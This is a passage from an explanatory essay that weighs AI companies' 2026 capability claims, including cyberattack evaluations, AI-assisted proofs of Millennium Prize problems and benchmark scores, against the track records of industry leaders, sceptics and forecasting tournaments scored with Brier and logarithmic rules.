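The simulated networks had no human defenders and lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The developer Willison (2026) took the results as support for Anthropic's claims, while the journalist Tom Quinn wrote that it was still unclear whether the model was a fundamental threat to cybersecurity. Both were right, because the tests confirmed the model's ability to attack such systems but did not establish how large a threat it posed.

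A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since a model that succeeds half the time on average would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about one time in six. The first success at Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of improvement.

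The institute, an independent body that sells no AI, twice underestimated how fast the technology was improving. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend.

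The timing of Anthropic's other confirmed claim was suspicious. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq the same week. Alpöge wrote that a cynical reading of the timing was false, but his denial is weak evidence because he would presumably have made it either way.

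Readers hardly needed to rely on his honesty, because he published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel does the checking. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The kernel follows strict rules, so the check does not depend on a language model's judgement.

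Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* predicted that the review would take weeks, but it took about a day. The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in it. They ran several independent checkers on an inert copy of the proof in case the original files contained malicious code. A Russian report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), adds that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, though a few further checks were still running on 22 November.

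The certificate doesn't cover how much of the work Claude did, and the only account of that is Alpöge's. He said that he chose the approach, which built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He admitted that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his explanation of them "might make zero sense". Newspapers also repeated his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version, and he later apologised for a joke about it.

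The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to pay its $1 million prize. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement historic but predicted an "arduous" journey to "rigorous human understanding". The delay is due to the prize rules rather than doubt about the proof. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from before modern AI and require a proof to be both correct and broadly accepted by mathematicians.

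Wang's post about the arrival of superintelligence came two days after Alpöge's announcement, and Common Dreams describes it as an implicit reaction. No software can confirm that the proof means superintelligence has arrived. The proof shows that a person working with an AI can do something no person had managed alone, in a field where software can check whether an answer is right.

### Overstated: a perfect score

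In September OpenAI said that its new model GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small games whose rules nobody explains. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own way of managing context, which controls what information from earlier in the game remains available to the model.

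A student might score 63% in an ordinary exam and almost 100% with her own filing system for her notes. An employer who will let her use the system may care more about the second mark, but only the first allows a fair comparison with other students. ARC Prize likewise treats 62.7% as Astra's like-for-like score, so OpenAI's claim was overstated as a comparison with other models. A sceptic who dismissed the result as a trick would also be exaggerating, because the best score when the test came out in March was about 0.5%.

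### Unresolved: fluids, particles and an enzyme

OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, is close to confirmation. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force. As a whirlpool in the fluid stretches, its core shrinks and spins faster until, after a finite time, the solution is no longer smooth. The Clay institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI said it had settled the two that ask for a proof of breakdown.

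Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the 166-page proof, partly because OpenAI had also published a Lean version, but could learn very little from it. Then a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. The problem has probably been solved, but perhaps not by the argument in the paper. The BBC's judgement, reported in UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, is that people have not verified the solution with the same confidence as the Riemann proof.

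Credit is also in dispute. Seymour alleges that OpenAI's models started from work by Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. But the two had used OpenAI's coding tool for nearly a year, and the company cannot rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped to improve its models. Outsiders cannot check what was in the models' training data.

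OpenAI had set its model to work on all six of the Clay problems that were still open, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." That remark seems out of character for a company that exaggerates everything. But low expectations make the success sound better, so it is only weak evidence that insiders were surprised.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Clay problem. It said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, has sound foundations. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof because a committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that it is correct. That is a respectable reason for delay, but for now everyone else has to rely on OpenAI's word.

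The enzyme claim also raises the question of who deserves credit. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The enzymes can be real and new to the published literature even if Claude contributed little. A record of what the group told the model, and when, would help show how much Claude contributed.

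None of these claims has turned out to be made up. When a claim went beyond the evidence, the problem was usually in what the result was compared with, how credit was assigned, or what people inferred from it. But these claims are not a random sample of what companies say, because companies choose which results to publish in a checkable form and have good reason to choose ones that will pass. Even if every published proof were correct, we could not infer from that whether Anthropic counts its AI-written code fairly.

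### What company leaders predicted

Leaders' forecasts are harder to grade than their claims about existing systems, because they rarely say exactly what would count as success. These five at least came with dates:

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human", probably next year, within two years | April 2026 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI, probably "during this president's term" | January 2029 |
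| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026–2027 | End of 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve | September 2025 and March 2026 |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can "figure out novel insights", likely in 2026 | End of 2026 |

Musk's prediction is the clearest failure. Few people would say that AI had become smarter than the smartest human by April 2026, and earlier that year Musk himself was still predicting that it would happen by the end of the year. In 2020 he had told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and he attributed very clever people's doubts to hubris.

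Amodei made his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, he was badly wrong. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Yet the figure Anthropic later published was over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and it would surely have said "over 90%" if it could. The two figures may measure different things, since engineers throw away a lot of code before merging it.

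On the published measure, Amodei's prediction had not come true at his own company by his deadline. But Anthropic also says that the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, and a listener who had predicted 10% instead would have been much further off than he was. All these figures come from Anthropic, so even a listener who uses them to show that its chief executive was wrong has to trust the company a little.

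Amodei's other forecast, from an essay on export controls, has another year left. It sets a lower bar than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a system could be smarter than almost all humans without greatly exceeding the best of them. Altman's AGI forecast has two years left. His forecast about novel insights, from his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, seems to have come true, if proving something nobody had proved before counts as a novel insight.

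### What sceptics predicted

Sceptics have given fewer dates, perhaps because someone who expects nothing to happen has no particular day to name:

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | None |
| Gary Marcus, May 2022 | AI will still be unable to do five tasks, such as cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | 2029 |
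| Steven Pinker, 2023 | He doubts that AI will "improve exponentially" | None |
| Yann LeCun, January 2025 | "Nobody in their right mind" will make today's kind of language model the central part of an AI system | January 2030 |

LeCun's first prediction, made in 2022, failed within about a year, when chatbots began to answer the question about a moving table correctly. He had argued that no text explains something so obvious. A defender could reply that transcripts of his interview then did, but the chatbots could also handle versions of the problem he had never mentioned. LeCun can still make the narrower argument that describing a moving table is easier than predicting what a real one will do, as a robot must.

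Marcus was more careful and offered Musk a $100,000 bet, which Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five tasks in 2029. Besides cooking, the tasks were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet.

A proof from 2026 bears directly on the last of Marcus's tasks. OpenAI's system produced its Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, which would have astonished most people in 2022. But Hansen's team found that the Lean version did not match the paper, as Marcus's task requires it to, so even this famous example may not pass. Marcus also asked for a system that can do this with arbitrary proofs. His kitchen task will probably take longer to meet.

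Marcus has also been right about dates. In 2024 he offered Musk another bet, of $1 million, that AI would not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. He also forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and on the usual definitions it didn't. Marcus deserves some credit over Musk for this, but the forecast was easy, because the same forecast made every year since the 1950s would almost always have been right.

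Marcus's conclusions held up less well when he based them on particular failures. In 2022 he pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. He took such mistakes as evidence that making models larger would not be enough. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do the sum.

### Pinker and Alexander

Those who argued with Marcus at the time included Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 20%. In September 2026 he challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about the danger, and Pinker declined in an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker dismissed such debates as a spectator sport and argued that doomsday scenarios are based on confusing intelligence with a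 desire to dominate. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents more seriously. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release their products so recklessly.

Alexander's reply called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and accused him of making the same mistake three times. Each time, Pinker doubted how far AI would improve, and the next models were better. In 2019, when GPT-2 was new, he apparently thought it implausible that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 he guessed that larger models would not overcome the failures Marcus had found. In 2023 he noted that chatbots could not work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

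Pinker's admission is stronger evidence than Alexander's list, because it put his reputation for sober judgement at risk and he made it before the list was published. He also conceded the main charge, that he had expected too little of language models. He did not concede that the danger is real, and his mistake about what the models could do doesn't show that he is wrong about whether an intelligent machine would want power.

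The charge about exponential improvement depends on the measure. Alexander relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The research organisation Epoch AI says that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Each extra point multiplies a model's odds of solving a given problem by roughly the same amount, so a straight line on the index is exponential growth in those odds. METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, has also grown exponentially. Pinker could still claim that the straight line proves him right, and because he named no measure, nobody can say for certain that he was wrong.

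Like Brock, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity, and he adds in his letter that a system's knowledge is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander answers with a 2017 spoof in which Ben Garfinkel and others argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size is not a single quantity. It is hard to say whether a snake is bigger than a person, because it is longer but not as tall. But a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person, and Alexander thinks GPT-6 is just as plainly more intelligent than GPT-2. He also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores.

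The spoof is a good answer to the claim that no such comparison makes sense. The research on test scores is less decisive. Language models' abilities may have risen together because companies made the models larger and trained them on more data of every kind, just as children's vocabulary and shoe size rise together because children grow. Abilities that need something else might not follow that pattern. Neither argument addresses Pinker's point about observation and experiment, which resembles Donovan's.

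### A forecast from outside the companies

Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. None of the group was selling a language model, so their record helps show whether forecasts come too early only when companies make them.

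In February 2026 Kokotajlo's group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that measures such as test scores and company revenues had moved at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected the best coding agents to score 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the actual score was about 75%. They judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

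They graded their own forecasts, but their main finding was that they had been too optimistic about speed, which self-serving graders would not want to report. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario placed in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would take 35 months and happen in March 2028. This estimate is rough because AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, and because the grading stops before the hacking and mathematics results of 2026. Even if the scenario's events happened a year late, they could still greatly surprise most sceptics.

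Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021, covering each year up to 2026. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it got a bunch of things right and a bunch wrong but held up pretty well overall. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond, but stopped before the part that sceptics would most have disputed, so the story's success is little evidence about that part.

Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive by 2027, although people often treat the scenario as a promise that it will. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

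### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Both sides publish lists of the other's mistakes, and such a list can easily make someone's record look worse than it is. Suppose a forecaster makes 50 predictions and gets 40 right. An opponent who prints only the ten failures will make him look incompetent without misquoting him. Alexander chose which of Pinker's mistakes to list, all three of them, and a critic of Alexander would have chosen differently.

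Opponents can also turn a remark into a prediction. In November 2024 an interviewer asked Altman what he was excited about in 2025. He answered "AGI", then said he was more excited about having a child. Critics have since quoted the first answer as a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2025. He may have meant that, or that he looked forward to working on it. It is fairer to hold him to the forecast he made two months later, that AGI would probably come before January 2029.

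Vague wording also makes predictions hard to judge, usually to the forecaster's advantage. In Amodei's prediction, "the code" could mean the world's code or Anthropic's. Marcus published an essay in 2022 called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The technology has improved enormously since then, but he can reply that companies got past the wall by adding other methods to larger models. Whether this is a fair reading of his prediction depends on what he meant by a wall. Words like "may", "probably" and "most likely" are compatible with almost any outcome unless the speaker attaches a number.

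A single result isn't enough to judge a forecast, even one that gives a probability. Suppose Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, a sceptic gives it 5%, and a listener finds them equally credible. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, she should favour the sceptic by only about 56 to 44, because Alexander gave that outcome 75% and the sceptic gave it 95%. If it does arrive, she should favour Alexander by 83 to 17. Researchers can judge forecasters better by scoring many people on many questions, as some panels have done.

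A missed deadline is even weaker evidence about whether superintelligence is possible. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it is possible and, if it is, a 5% chance that somebody would have built it by now. Learning that nobody has should lower the 80% to about 79%. Musk's missed deadlines are evidence about his reliability as a forecaster and about how soon superintelligence might arrive, but even ten more would make little difference to the estimate of whether it is possible.

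### How far to discount each side

The record justifies more trust in some kinds of company claims than in others. When a company says that its model can do something and outsiders can test it, the claim deserves considerable trust even before they finish. A sceptic who had bet against all the claims above would so far have lost money. Suspicion is more warranted for the parts that outsiders can't test, such as who deserves the credit. If a company withholds the evidence altogether, as OpenAI has with Yang–Mills, it is better to wait before judging the claim.

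A listener should discount leaders' dates more heavily. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within six months, but fourteen months later Anthropic still put the share somewhere above 80%. One forecast is a poor basis for a rule, but a listener might reasonably double Amodei's timelines. In January 2025 he predicted that AI would overtake almost all humans at almost everything in roughly one to three years. Doubling that gives a date between 2027 and the beginning of 2031, which most of the public would still find startlingly soon. No such multiplier can be calculated for Musk, because the event he keeps predicting has not happened.

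Sceptics have earned trust by doubting that AGI would arrive soon, though those forecasts were easier to get right. They have lost trust by naming things that language models would never do, especially when they reasoned from the current model's mistakes. When LeCun or Marcus says that language models are missing something, a listener should ask for a task and a date, which Marcus has sometimes given. Most of the five tasks in Marcus's bet fall well short of superintelligence, so he could lose the bet and still be right that superintelligence is far off.

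People can misjudge a fast-moving technology in either direction without wanting to, so the direction of their errors doesn't establish a motive. Company leaders, who profit from excitement, have mostly predicted advances too early, and sceptics with reputations to defend have been too cautious. That pattern is consistent with motive, but Kokotajlo's group also predicted advances too early and had no product to sell. The AI Security Institute was too cautious, even though it had no theory of language models to protect.

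## Do sceptical forecasters do better?

In the largest tournament yet held on risks to humanity's survival, the group that expected less of AI did worse on the AI questions and about as well overall. This is evidence about doubt but not about distrust, because forecasters can doubt that AI will advance quickly without distrusting the companies that build it. A forecaster may give AGI by 2030 a 1% chance because inventions usually take longer than that, and still believe every number OpenAI publishes. Another may think OpenAI's executives are liars but expect AGI soon because she has watched independent test scores rise. A tournament can measure how well each of them judges AI, but its organisers would also have to ask them whom they trust to learn whether distrust helped.

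### How forecasts are scored

Tournaments commonly use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the scorer counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then squares the gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely confident mistake scores 1, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

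In 2022 superforecasters and experts estimated when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. The experts did slightly better, but both groups did much worse than a 50% forecast, which would have scored 0.25.

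If no AI had reached the standard, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, where lower is better. The superforecasters would then have beaten the experts by 0.007, but they would lose by 0.12 if an AI did reach it. Their lower forecast had the better expected score only if the true chance was below about 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

Squaring the gap rewards honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, she will score 0.21 on average. If she says 10% to seem hard-headed, or 50% to be safe, she will average a worse score of 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The illustrator faces no penalty for telling a pollster that image generators will never improve, but in a tournament any exaggeration would worsen her expected score.

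The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. It depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so the experts score much better on the medal question, having given it almost four times the superforecasters' probability. Anyone who had called the medal impossible would get an infinitely bad score, which no other forecasts could offset. A sceptic who means that superintelligence is very unlikely should therefore avoid saying 0%.

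Small differences in the Brier score matter over many questions. On one set of questions from ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI systems and people, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.111 for superforecasters' median forecasts and 0.145 for the public's.

### The tournament of 2022

The medal forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts how he and Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers in a four-year competition run by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. They grouped the most accurate 2% of the volunteers, the superforecasters, into teams that beat even professional intelligence analysts.

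Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity took part in the 2022 tournament. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and then joined mixed groups, submitting new forecasts along the way. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked soon enough to award prizes for accuracy, so for the distant questions it tried rewarding those who best predicted what other participants would say.

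The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Participants could earn money by being persuasive, but four months of discussion changed few minds, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. One participant blamed the format, since people argued in comment threads and often waited days for a reply.

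The superforecasters' record is a limited reason to side with them, because they earned it on questions that resolved within about two years. The experts were also unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who already feared for humanity may have been more willing to sign up and to stay.

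The participants who best predicted other people's answers estimated lower risks of catastrophe and extinction. This slightly favours the sceptics if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting the future, which the institute was still testing.

The extinction figures may also depend heavily on how people express them. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees expected the effect to be smaller among the participants, who were more used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect would be larger than the sixfold gap between 1% and 6%.

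### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
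| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who doubted it more, were further off every time.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters had expected less progress than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which lowered their scores on AI but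 raised them on climate.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

However, individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules. One was to predict no change, which is the most sceptical forecast possible, and the other was to extend the current trend. Predicting no change did well because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. It would have done terribly on the AI tests, because scores rose faster than either group expected. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

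The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores are little help in deciding whether to believe the 20% or the 9%.

This may be partly because the participants who were most and least concerned about AI had given surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people expect the same test scores in 2025 but disagree about whether AI will kill everyone by 2100, we can't use the 2025 scores to judge which of them is right.

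In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get round this by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

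One question from the 2022 tournament may separate the two groups' scores sooner. Participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave it 1% and experts 9%. If he says so, superforecasters will score about 0.98 and experts about 0.83, where lower is better. If he doesn't, both will score almost 0, with the superforecasters slightly ahead.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

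Since June 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a new group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

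*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted about AGI in spring 2026. The institute defined AGI as an AI system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as a person. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. The median chance was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

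Both years leave out the 20% chance that AGI will not arrive this century. If it does, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held all of these median opinions would give AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2057. The experts were also predicting a vote, so a panellist who thought his colleagues were easily impressed could give an early date without believing that the machine would really be AGI.

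This definition, like Amodei's forecast of AI smarter than almost all humans, describes something less capable than superintelligence. The panel's dates are therefore only indirect evidence of when superintelligence might arrive.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in a 2023 survey. It leaves open whether the researchers had learned from progress or were following an old habit of predicting AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. LEAP's date of 2050 was 24 years ahead, which fits the habit. But 2061 was more than 40 years ahead when it was published, so researchers have not simply kept AGI at a fixed distance.

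By 2026 the superforecasters were no longer more sceptical than the experts on every question. Their median date for AI succeeding at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 had also raised their ratings of how much AI will matter by 2040 more than the experts had. On a ten-point scale where electricity rates 8, their average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's barely changed.

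In February 2026 the institute also reported when each group expected AI to overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. If people resist the idea of clever machines because they like to feel superior, superforecasters should have given the latest date.

Although the superforecasters gave an early date for AI to win, many of them thought that a win would prove little, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Their reasons were that the human scores date from 2024, that many questions are about weather, sport and share prices, on which AI has plenty of data, and that so many systems compete that one may eventually win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in playing down a machine that does the same work, but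 it was passing on the superforecasters' own reasons.

### How the panel has done so far

Late in 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts.

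The apparent five years' progress in a few weeks was measured on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. The best models had each solved one when the experts answered, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had in effect predicted two for 2026, which was three too few.

AI also progressed quickly on METR's measure of how long a task it can complete. In spring 2026, the longest tasks a model could complete 80% of the time were those that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, slightly above the public's forecast and close to the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

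The experts disagreed widely about mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Clay institute's Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter at most 30%. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to have settled the question 14 years before the deadline, unless the Forecasting Research Institute waits for the Clay institute to award the prize. If the question resolves as "yes", a forecast of 81% would score 0.04, one of 60% would score 0.16, and one of 30% would score 0.49.

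Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch AI had declared the collection's hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

The panel also offers a rough test of whether working in the AI industry makes people predict faster progress. The institute compared the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry staff, two groups at a time. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This should surprise sceptics who assume that industry staff exaggerate, although only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The chief executives, however, publicly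 predicted far faster progress than the panel did.

### Early and late timelines

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for the public, runs a yearly survey that allows a more direct comparison between people with early and late timelines. As Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain, 421 people answered the first survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025:

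| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts set the standard of 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
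| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted the results of the technical tests well, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. They were also overconfident about revenue. Some gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did, compared with 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified.

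Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the five technical tests, this group averaged −0.014 and those with later timelines averaged +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Those with later timelines did very slightly better, but if timelines had nothing to do with accuracy, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

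This is a weak test of scepticism. The respondents mostly came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and 90% of them expected such machines by 2040, so the "late" group would count as believers almost anywhere else. People who expect AGI late may also expect fast progress on tests. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argues that AGI is decades away, largely because he thinks test scores are a poor guide to how close it is. Even if he forecast every score correctly, that would not be evidence for or against his timeline.

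### Fast years and related questions

AI has improved quickly since 2022, and when progress is fast, forecasters who always expect a lot will score well whether or not they understand the field. Suppose an optimist gives every AI milestone a 70% chance and a sceptic gives every one 30%. If eight out of ten milestones happen, the optimist's average Brier score is 0.17 and the sceptic's is 0.41 (lower is better). If only two happen, the scores are reversed. Either way, neither forecaster has shown any ability to tell which milestones AI will reach.

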